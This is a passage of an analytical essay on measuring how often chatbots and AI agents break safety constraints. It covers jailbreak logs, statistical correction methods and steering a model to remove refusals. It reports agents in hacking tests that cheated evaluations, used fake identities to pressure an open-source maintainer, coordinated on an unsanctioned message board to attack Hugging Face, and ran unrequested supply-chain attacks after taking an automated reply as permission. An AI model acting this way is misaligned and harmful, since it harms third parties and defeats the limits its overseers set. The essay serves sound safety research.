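*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of putting pressure on the same three chatbots. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. In one condition, the patient followed a planned path regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, a planner checked each reply for signs of weakness and chose what the patient would try next. Each conversation ended at the first breach.

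| Chatbot | Breached, planned path | Average turn of breach, planned path | Average turn of breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98.0% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78.0% | 8.69 | 4.02 |

Within 20 turns, 87.3% of conversations on the planned path and 88% of the adaptive ones ended in a breach. But adapting cut the average time to a breach from 9.21 turns to 4.64, so with a limit of five turns, adaptive probing would probably have looked far more effective than the planned path.

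The 87.3% comes from conversations whose planned path led towards a breach from the start, so it isn't an ordinary rate, even though the patient wasn't reacting to the chatbot. One patient, a man who had recently stopped drinking, first asked for practical advice, then pressed the chatbot to become his private sponsor and keep his secrets from the authorities. Cheng and colleagues describe the patient as the adversary in their simulation and say that the results aren't an estimate of risk for real people.

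The timing suggests that the risk of a breach increased during the planned conversations. If the risk were the same at every turn, an 87.3% breach rate over 20 turns would imply an average breach at about turn 7.3, earlier than the observed average of 9.21. Erosion could explain the difference, but the patients also spent the early turns on everyday matters, when there was little to breach. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the boundary-testing question early in some conversations and late in others.

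About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious patient that they would definitely be fine. Such promises can harm someone with an anxiety disorder, but most jailbreak judges wouldn't count them. Language that permitted or approved of self-harm was much rarer.

A persistent adversary can produce a much steeper decline on forbidden content. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the 51st, depending on the model and the harmful prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B on the first prompt, which was medical, it fell from 90% to 46% by the sixth reply and to 28% by the 51st, so most of the decline happened in the first few exchanges. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the history before later replies might already have included violations.

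### Ordinary users who try again

There is no sharp line between attacker search and ordinary use, because ordinary users also retry by asking for a new answer, rephrasing a question or arguing with a refusal. Editing a message or regenerating a reply removes the old version from the conversation history, as backtracking does in an attack, while rephrasing in the next message leaves the refusal in the history.

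These retries belong in the ordinary rate because they are part of how people use chatbots. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gives away the ending 5% of the time when the subject comes up. A customer who asks for two new answers sees three in total, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one gives away the ending is 14.3%. The average across customers rises only to 5.9% if one in ten does this, but to 14.3% if all of them do, which is much closer to the spoiler-hunters' single-pass rate of 20%.

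In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for reality distortion, the most common pattern was users actively seeking confirmation, with questions such as "am I crazy?", and building on it. Cheng and colleagues argue that people in distress often ask about the same worry repeatedly. Neither group reports the share of all conversations that include these behaviors.

Repetition in public logs can't show that share either. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* started with about a million English conversations from WildChat-4.8M and had 247,830 left after filtering out repeated phrasing. The paper treats the drop as a sign that many queries recur often. But one person retrying, a thousand people copying the same template and an automated script would all produce similar repetition.

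Users also choose which answers to keep, and may favour wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more positive ratings than average. A user who regenerates an answer until it feels right may therefore settle on one that confirms a mistake, without intending to get round a safeguard.

### Famous cases and rare events

Much of the concern about long chats comes from cases that ended badly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* lists several, including a teenager who died by suicide after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and observes that the harmful response is rarely the first one. The researchers acknowledge that such accounts don't establish what caused the harm. One of their examples, an eating-disorder chatbot called Tessa, followed fixed rules and had no safety training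 that could weaken during a conversation.

The cases can't supply a rate because people heard about them only after the harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has the same limitation by design. It covers the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom had already appeared in the press, and it excludes logs without signs of delusion. The logs can help researchers understand how these conversations unfold, but they omit every conversation that went well.

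Famous cases would also tend to be long even if models never drifted. Suppose 1% of conversations contain 500 replies, the rest contain five, and every reply has the same tiny chance of being harmful. About half of all harmful replies would then occur in the long conversations.

Even a very rare failure can produce a steady supply of such cases. If one conversation in a million fails, a billion conversations produce a thousand failures, enough for nearly three news stories a day for a year. Sharma and colleagues similarly estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion daily at the rate they measured.

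Rare failures are also easy to miss in a sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, yet a service with a billion conversations would have about a hundred of them.

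## How often agents break constraints without an attacker

An agent can break a rule even when the user sends one reasonable request and does nothing else. The agent tries an action, meets an obstacle, tries something else and keeps what works. A jailbreaker searches for a way past a chatbot's rules in much the same way, but in an agent run the system under test does the searching.

An agent's retries belong in the ordinary success rate, because the agent would make them for any user who gave it the same task. They don't bias the rate as a jailbreaker's retries do, by pushing it above anything an ordinary user would see. Unlike the target of a backtracking attack, the agent can also normally see its failed attempts in its history.

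### When every permitted route fails

Suppose the bookshop uses an agent to order books, and a customer wants an out-of-print novel. The agent can ask any of ten suppliers, report that the book is unavailable, or charge a copy to a rival shop's account, which the owner has forbidden. At each step it picks at random among the options it hasn't tried, and it is 100 times as likely to pick any given supplier as to report the book unavailable or to use the rival's account.

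| Suppliers that have the book | Chance that the agent uses the rival's account |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% |
| Each with a 50% chance | 0.3% |
| None | 50% |

Once all ten suppliers have said no, the agent can only give up or use the rival's account, and it is equally likely to do either. Its preferences are the same in every row, but a violation is 500 times as likely on an impossible order as on an easy one. A violation rate measured on impossible tasks therefore doesn't show how often the agent breaks constraints in routine work, and a clean record on easy tasks doesn't show what it does when it is stuck.

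The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen real agents search like this in tests of hacking skill, where the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, within rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs, although no prompt asked for it. Models often tried several methods across a test, and sometimes more than one in a single run. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor that may have missed some, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

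Fairly realistic pressures, such as looming deadlines, also dramatically increased misbehaviour in a study led by Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025).

### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

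The published totals allow a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Several of the 19 actions came from the same run, so the share of runs that went wrong is lower than 19/122 (16%). The other five models had no violations in 44 runs, which is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if all five had the same violation rate, this result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6.6% per run.

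These rates were measured without an attacker, but they aren't deployment rates, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without leaving the intended scope. This makes those runs similar to the bottom row of the bookshop table. But AISI notes that the seemingly impossible task doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed.

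The rules were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. A count of violations doesn't distinguish an agent that misunderstands its scope from one that ignores it. Few people would call deceiving a stranger with fake identities a misunderstanding, but for milder actions the count depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary, much as a jailbreak rate depends on the judge.

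### Runs that influence one another

The 43 Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. Nine violations in 43 runs might therefore reflect one unusual run and its consequences more than a tendency to break constraints in about a fifth of runs.

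The same problem appeared on a much larger scale earlier that month, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

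Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%. If the runs had been independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But these agents shared ideas, assigned one another tasks and responded to the same messages. When the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the number of independent runs that would carry as much information is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

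With n = 1,200 and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 92, and the margin of error grows to 10 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10 and the margin is 31 points. These correlations are illustrative, since we can't estimate from a single outbreak how much another would differ.

METR analysed only the agents that used the board, so the 58% describes agents that had already found others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 in all, the 700 would be 3.5% of them. The agents that came across the board had been looking for ways to cheat, usually after OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task, so most of them were probably stuck.

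The best-of-K formula assumes independent attempts, so it is also unreliable when runs are dependent. At the same average violation rate, positively correlated runs are less likely to produce at least one violation than the formula predicts, but more likely to produce hundreds at once. Communication between agents can also raise the average rate, because an agent may learn from another about a forbidden route it wouldn't have thought of.

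### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI followed up in September 2026 with a simulation that tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other systems rely on in order to reach those systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

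These percentages count only completed attacks, not failed attempts, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. But Astra attempted a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

As in July, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed the unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI has said that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing models, which suggests that it drew on them in designing the test. A scenario based on past failures is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats them, but like a benchmark built from jailbreaks that have already worked, it will produce more failures than a typical task. The 29.2% is best read as an estimate of how often Astra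 breaks its constraints once it reaches a situation that tempts agents to do so. The test can't measure how often such situations arise.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A person might have refused permission and prevented some of Astra's attacks, so the test may overstate what Astra would do under supervision, though it better represents an agent left running overnight.

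Clearer rules seem to help a great deal. AISI also ran the test with rewritten instructions that restricted the agent to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. MindStudio, a software vendor, gives counts for what appears to be the same change. Astra left the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs before the rewrite and 2 of 500 after it. If these counts are right, a few sentences in the prompt cut the rate by a factor of 30, from 12.0% to 0.4%. The 12.0% presumably comes from a different version of the test than the 29.2%, or counts different behaviour.

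AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

### Opposite rankings without an attacker

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test of whether a model leaves its assigned scope when a task is hard or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results, which rank the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation.

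| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the assigned scope on a hard or impossible task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol ran without its production safeguards in OpenAI's test. Neither test involved an attacker, and both put the agent under pressure from its own task, yet they support opposite conclusions about which model is safer. Training may be part of the reason. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment over Sol's, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning to avoid another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering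 independent findings, although the system card included them.

Evaluators, like attackers, can search for failures by trying many scenarios, then publish the ones in which a model misbehaves. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that earlier red-teaming has been criticised for finding concerning behaviour by deliberately looking for it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) instead vary 12 features of the environment and estimate how much each one changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also guard against circular analysis, which means using the same data to select an effect and to measure it. This design is good for learning what makes violations more likely, but estimating how often they occur in ordinary use also requires knowing how common each feature is in real work.

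### Early or late in a run

Let h_t be the chance that an agent commits its first violation at step t, given that it has committed none before. The chance of a violation by step T is then

1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

As with conversations, this rises with length even if h_t is constant. A rise in h_t doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's respect for the rules is weakening. In the example where no copies are available, the chance that the agent uses the rival's account is 0.1% at the first step, 1% after nine suppliers have said no and 50% after ten. The chance rises because the agent runs out of permitted options, while its preferences stay fixed.

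The incidents fit this pattern reasonably well. In AISI's account, the agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. In METR's, agents with impossible tasks had set up the message board by July 8 and spent days on ways to fool the scoring system before the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Both accounts describe the order of events but don't give a violation rate for each step. AISI's simulation suggests that a long run may not be necessary, because Astra received the earlier failures as a summary. To separate the effect of failure from that of length, researchers would have to give some agents the summary at the start and others a long run of successful work, then present both groups with the same obstacle.

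Experiments on goal drift come closer to testing the effect of run length. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues had agents spend part of a run on an intermediate goal, then measured how far they departed from the goal they were supposed to pursue. One condition involved only the switch between goals, and another added adversarial pressure. All the agents drifted more after a longer intermediate phase, though the amount varied a lot between models. Because one condition had no adversarial pressure, this is some of the best evidence that agents can drift further in longer runs without it. But a longer intermediate phase also adds more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal to the history, so the history's content changes along with its length.

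Newer models are better at sticking to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and most of the latest models kept to that goal even under adversarial pressure. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. An agent that takes over another's unfinished work, or reads its messages, could pick up a bad plan in the same way.

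An agent can also break a constraint while sticking to its goal. For example, an agent that breaks the law to increase the hedge fund's profits hasn't drifted from its goal. The agents in AISI's July test, if anything, stuck to their goals too closely. A model that improves on tests of goal drift could therefore break more constraints, because it is less likely to give up.

### Jailbreak rates as a guide to agents

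A jailbreak success rate probably far overestimates how often agents break constraints in routine work. A coding agent that fixes a bug with the tools it has will seldom meet a rule that stands in its way, and no attacker is trying to persuade it to break one. Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, or about one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. All four came from hacking tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet access. The figure leaves out milder violations and anything the reviewing model missed, and many of the transcripts may never have given the agent a tempting way to break a rule.

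OpenAI has data closer to everyday work, from a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those its staff give its coding agent, Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. That could mean 2 flags against 4 or 2,000 against 4,000, so the ratio doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Incidents that users share can't be used to estimate how often agents break constraints, because people post the conversations that surprise them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 cases of what it calls scheming in more than 18,000 transcripts posted on X, or about 4%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The number of credible incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, which could reflect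 worse behaviour, wider use of agents or more interest in posting about them.

A jailbreak rate may overstate or understate how often an agent breaks constraints under pressure from its own task. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model recognises and refuses a harmful request. In these agent tests, the request was legitimate, and the model had to notice that one way of carrying it out was not. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models, including jailbreaks by attackers that weren't used in its training. Astra also stayed within scope far more often than Sol in OpenAI's test with hard and impossible tasks, but it completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation.

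## Estimating the unattacked rate from attack logs

Researchers who want an unattacked rate often have little besides attack logs, so they may try to correct the rate measured under attack. They can remove the effect of retries fairly easily if the log includes the refused questions, but the effect of the attacker's wording is much harder to remove, and impossible with some logs.

### Weighting a conversation by its acceptance probabilities

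Suppose an attacker asks the bookshop's chatbot five questions in turn and retries each one until the chatbot answers. With no limit on backtracks, every run succeeds, so the searched rate is 100%. To get the rate without retries, a researcher has to count each success as only a fraction of one. The right fraction is the chance that the chatbot would have accepted all five questions the first time:

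weight = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

Here qᵢ is the chance of acceptance at step i. If each chance is one half, the weight is 1/32, or 3.1%, which matches the single-pass rate in the earlier example.

A log doesn't list these chances, only how often the attacker tried. If the chatbot answered on the fourth try, 1/4 looks like a sensible estimate. But such estimates are too high on average, because the attacker stopped at the first success. When the true chance is one half, half of all runs get an answer on the first try and give an estimate of 1, a quarter give 1/2, an eighth give 1/3, and so on. If N is the number of tries and p is the true chance, then

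average of 1/N = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.693. The product over five steps then averages 16%, about five times the true 3.1%.

| True chance per step | Average of 1/N | True rate, five steps | Average estimate, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.3% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 0.032% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 0.001% | 0.11% |

The error grows as the target gets stricter, reaching a factor of about 110 in the last row. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove this error, because each run's estimate is too high by the same factor on average.

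The simplest remedy is to take a fixed number of samples at each step and use the fraction that the chatbot accepts. A researcher can do this afterwards by restoring the saved history at each step and asking, say, 20 more times. The samples should use fresh first questions from the attacker, because the search selected the wording that finally worked. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) note in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* that these fractions are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and so is the product of independent fractions. They object that the product is often zero. With ten samples per step and a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of the five steps has no acceptances 88% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. In the remaining cases, the estimate is eight or nine times too high on average.

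Another remedy is to keep asking questions until the chatbot has accepted a set number of them, r, which has to be at least two. Mendo and Hernando (2008) explain in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* that the unbiased estimate is then (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of questions asked. If the second acceptance comes on the seventh question, the estimate is 1/6, not 2/7. The plain ratio r/N is biased, and *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias may be considerable when r is small. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses the corrected formula for a related problem. Its program rejects candidate words that break a constraint, and it keeps sampling after finding an acceptable word so that it can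 estimate the acceptance probability without bias.

If the attacker stopped at the first acceptance and nobody can take more samples, the only unbiased estimate for a step is 1 if the chatbot accepted the first question and 0 if it didn't, regardless of what happened afterward. Multiplying these estimates over the steps gives 1 for a run with no refusals and 0 for any other run. The share of runs that reached the goal without backtracking is therefore an unbiased estimate of how often the attacker would succeed without meeting a refusal, and anyone with the attacker's full log can calculate it. This share is somewhat lower than the single-pass rate if some conversations would have recovered from a refusal.

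### Carrying several conversations forward

Acceptance probabilities measured along a single kept path describe only that path. Suppose the chatbot answers the first question half the time, and half of those answers are chatty and half are guarded. It then accepts each of the other four questions 90% of the time after a chatty answer and 10% of the time after a guarded one. The true single-pass rate is 16%, but a researcher who follows a chatty answer will estimate 33%, and one who follows a guarded answer will estimate 0.005%. Taking more samples along either path measures that path more precisely but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 16%. An attacker who can choose will keep the chatty answer, which leads to the higher estimate.

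Multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events, avoids this by carrying several survivors forward. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris about particles passing through nuclear shielding. Few particles get through, so the simulation divides the barrier into levels and copies each particle that reaches the next level. The copies then continue independently.

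In the bookshop, a researcher might start 100 conversations, of which about 50 get past the first question. Copying each survivor once brings the number back to 100, about 50 of which get past the second question. After five questions, about 50 conversations have succeeded, but the researcher has doubled the survivors four times, so the estimate is

50 / (100 × 2⁴) = 3.1%

This is the same as multiplying the fractions that passed each level. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) explains the same adjustment with coin flips, where each success counts as only a fraction of one to account for the copying that produced it. In a common variant, the researcher keeps the number of conversations fixed by drawing at random, with replacement, from the survivors at each level. Hodgson and colleagues report that both versions give unbiased estimates.

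Splitting is most useful when the chatbot rarely accepts a question. If it accepts each question 10% of the time, the single-pass rate is one in 100,000. A researcher who runs 1,000 conversations at each of the five levels asks 5,000 questions and gets an estimate with a typical error of about 21%, assuming all surviving conversations are equally likely to succeed. The same number of questions would allow about 4,500 single-pass attempts, with a 4% chance of at least one success.

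A backtracking attacker similarly continues from the most promising point it has reached, but in splitting the survivors are a random sample and the researcher counts the failures. The researcher also needs a measure of how close a conversation is to the forbidden output, such as the judge's score. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* calls finding a good measure highly non-trivial. A poor measure makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

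Splitting also works when a conversation continues past a refusal. The researcher can leave the refusal in the history and let the conversation run to its turn limit, so that the estimate includes conversations where the model refuses and later complies. Copying a chat is easy because the model receives the whole history at every turn. Copying an agent run is harder because the researcher also has to copy the files and websites that the agent has changed.

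With an attacker's messages, all this gives a single-pass rate. An ordinary rate also requires messages like those that ordinary users send.

### One weight for the replies and one for the messages

In principle, a researcher could correct for both the retries and the wording by reweighting each logged conversation. Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t, xₜ the model's reply and hₜ the history before that turn. In ordinary use, the probability of a whole conversation c is

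P(c) = product over all turns of P_user(uₜ | hₜ) × P_model(xₜ | hₜ, uₜ)

The bar means "given", so P_user(uₜ | hₜ) is the chance that an ordinary user sends that message after that history. The probability Q(c) that the same conversation appears in the attack log has the same form, with Q_user for the attacker's messages and Q_model for the replies that the attacker keeps. Let V(c) be 1 if the conversation contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary rate is the sum of P(c) × V(c) over all possible conversations. Multiplying and dividing by Q(c) gives

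ordinary rate = sum over c of Q(c) × [P(c) / Q(c)] × V(c)

This is the average of [P(c) / Q(c)] × V(c) over conversations drawn from the log. A researcher can therefore estimate the ordinary rate by giving each logged violation the weight P(c)/Q(c), adding up the weights and dividing by the number of logged conversations, including the failures. The weight is the product of two parts:

- The **reply weight** is the product over all turns of P_model(xₜ | hₜ, uₜ) / Q_model(xₜ | hₜ, uₜ).
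- The **message weight** is the product over all turns of P_user(uₜ | hₜ) / Q_user(uₜ | hₜ).

This method is called importance sampling, and acceptance weighting is a special case of it. If the target accepts a question with probability qₜ and the attacker discards every refusal, each accepted reply is 1/qₜ times as common in the log as in a single pass, so its reply weight is qₜ. Applying only the reply weight gives the rate for the attacker without retries. Also applying the message weight gives the rate for ordinary users.

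### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues applied the reply weight to single-message requests. Because the target model rarely gives harmful answers, they sampled from an altered version that gives them more often. They then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer.

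Angell and colleagues created the altered model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed that direction. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the altered model less like the original, so the weights on its answers vary more and the estimate gets noisier. To limit this, they could blend the two models' word choices or let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer. They chose the settings for each target model using a tenth of the requests.

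The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answer. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so it doesn't directly check the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

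Importance sampling also worked on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the failures were rare. But they had picked questions likely to cause these failures, because a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of causing one. They suggest that future work model the safe prompts people send and use that model to estimate how often failures occur.

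For conversations, they propose having a simulated user respond to the steered model and multiplying the reply weights over all turns. The same simulated user would write the messages in both the sampled and the target conversations, so the weight for user messages would be exactly 1. They haven't tested this version. Any mistakes in how the simulated user behaves would carry over to the estimate, and the noise would grow quickly with conversation length. If weighting one reply halves the effective number of samples, weighting ten independent replies would reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

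### Messages that ordinary users don't send

Applying the message weight to a real attack log is harder because attackers send messages that ordinary users almost never would. Suppose that 99% of logged attacks on the bookshop begin with a claim to be the novel's editor, which one ordinary customer in a million would make. The other 1% begin with a plain question that half of all customers ask. Based on the first message alone, each attack in the first group has a weight of about one in a million, and each in the second has a weight of 50.

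In a log of 1,000 attacks, about ten conversations then determine nearly the whole estimate. If none of the ten gives away the ending, the estimated ordinary rate is practically zero. If one does, the estimate is 5%, and if two do, it is 10%. The log can't produce an estimate near 0.1%, even if that is the true rate.

This log also leaves out half of the customers, because their opening messages never appear in it. A researcher can sometimes detect such a gap by checking whether the weights of all logged conversations average about 1, as they should when the log covers everything that ordinary users do. Here they average 0.5. But the check requires knowing how often ordinary users send each message, which is usually unknown. Estimating those probabilities with a simulated user is risky because the errors multiply across turns. If the simulator overstates the probability of each message by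 a factor of two, the weight of a 20-turn conversation will be about a million times too large.

### Histories with no refusals

Backtracking leaves out data that no weighting can recover. Full logs from an attacker like that of Russinovich and colleagues can record that a refusal happened, but not how the same conversation would have continued if the refusal had stayed in it.

For such a conversation, P(c) is above zero and Q(c) is zero, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the log has no such conversation to apply it to. The log would be the same whether the bookshop's chatbot became more guarded about the ending after a refusal, or apologised and gave the ending away when the customer complained.

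At best, the log can give a range for the overall violation rate. Let r be the share of ordinary conversations that contain a refusal, and let a be the violation rate in the rest. The overall rate is lowest, at (1 − r) × a, if no conversation with a refusal ends in a violation, and highest, at (1 − r) × a + r, if all of them do. If r is 10% and a is 0.1%, the range is 0.09% to 10.09%. To narrow it, researchers have to collect conversations in which the refusals stay in place.

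### Predicting more attempts

Several teams have developed ways to forecast failures from small samples. These methods usually extrapolate from a few attempts or requests to many of the same kind, so they don't estimate the failure rate in unattacked conversations from attacked ones.

The method in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* predicts how a success rate will rise with more attempts per goal. It describes the spread of difficulty across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. One of the curve's two parameters, α, determines how fast the success rate rises. If the attack has succeeded at least once on a share S(n) of goals after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

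S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

Suppose α is 0.4 and an attack has succeeded on 70% of goals after 100 attempts per goal. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 88%, but it would be almost 100% if all the goals were equally hard. Feng and colleagues tested forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 and reported an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction. The fitted curve applies only to the attacker, target, judge and set of goals that produced it.

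Extrapolating to fewer attempts is less informative when a study publishes only a best-of-K rate. A best-of-ten rate of 50% is compatible with any average success rate per attempt from 6.7%, if all goals are equally hard, to 50%, if half the goals always succeed and the rest never do. A researcher who has the results of individual attempts can calculate the average directly. Either way, the result is still a success rate under attack, not the unattacked rate.

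### Predicting new requests

Extrapolating from one wording to another is also hard, even when neither is a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues collected 25 paraphrases for each of 309 harmful requests, and the paraphrasing changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In the earlier example about xenophobic attitudes, the most effective paraphrase had a 28% chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Even if the other 24 never worked, the average over all 25 would be about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the original's probability. Testing only the original wording would badly underestimate the risk from people who make the same request in their own words.

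The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it is important to retest it. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 new answers for each request in a subset of 100, and the difference remained large.

| Model | Original requests with a harmful answer | Most harmful paraphrases with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

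With estimates for many wordings, they could forecast the risk from new ones. They used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict how likely the other 70% were to include at least one that was especially dangerous. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, the forecast probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts fitted the remaining paraphrases well, but this was a fairly easy test. Because the split was random, almost every remaining paraphrase had other versions of the same request among the tested ones. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst result already observed, because if no tested request exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new requests.

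A method that Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* can go further, because it extends the trend among the riskiest requests. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They rank the requests by this probability and fit a curve to the ten highest. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, the curve is

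−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The curve predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. That gives about one in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000, and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

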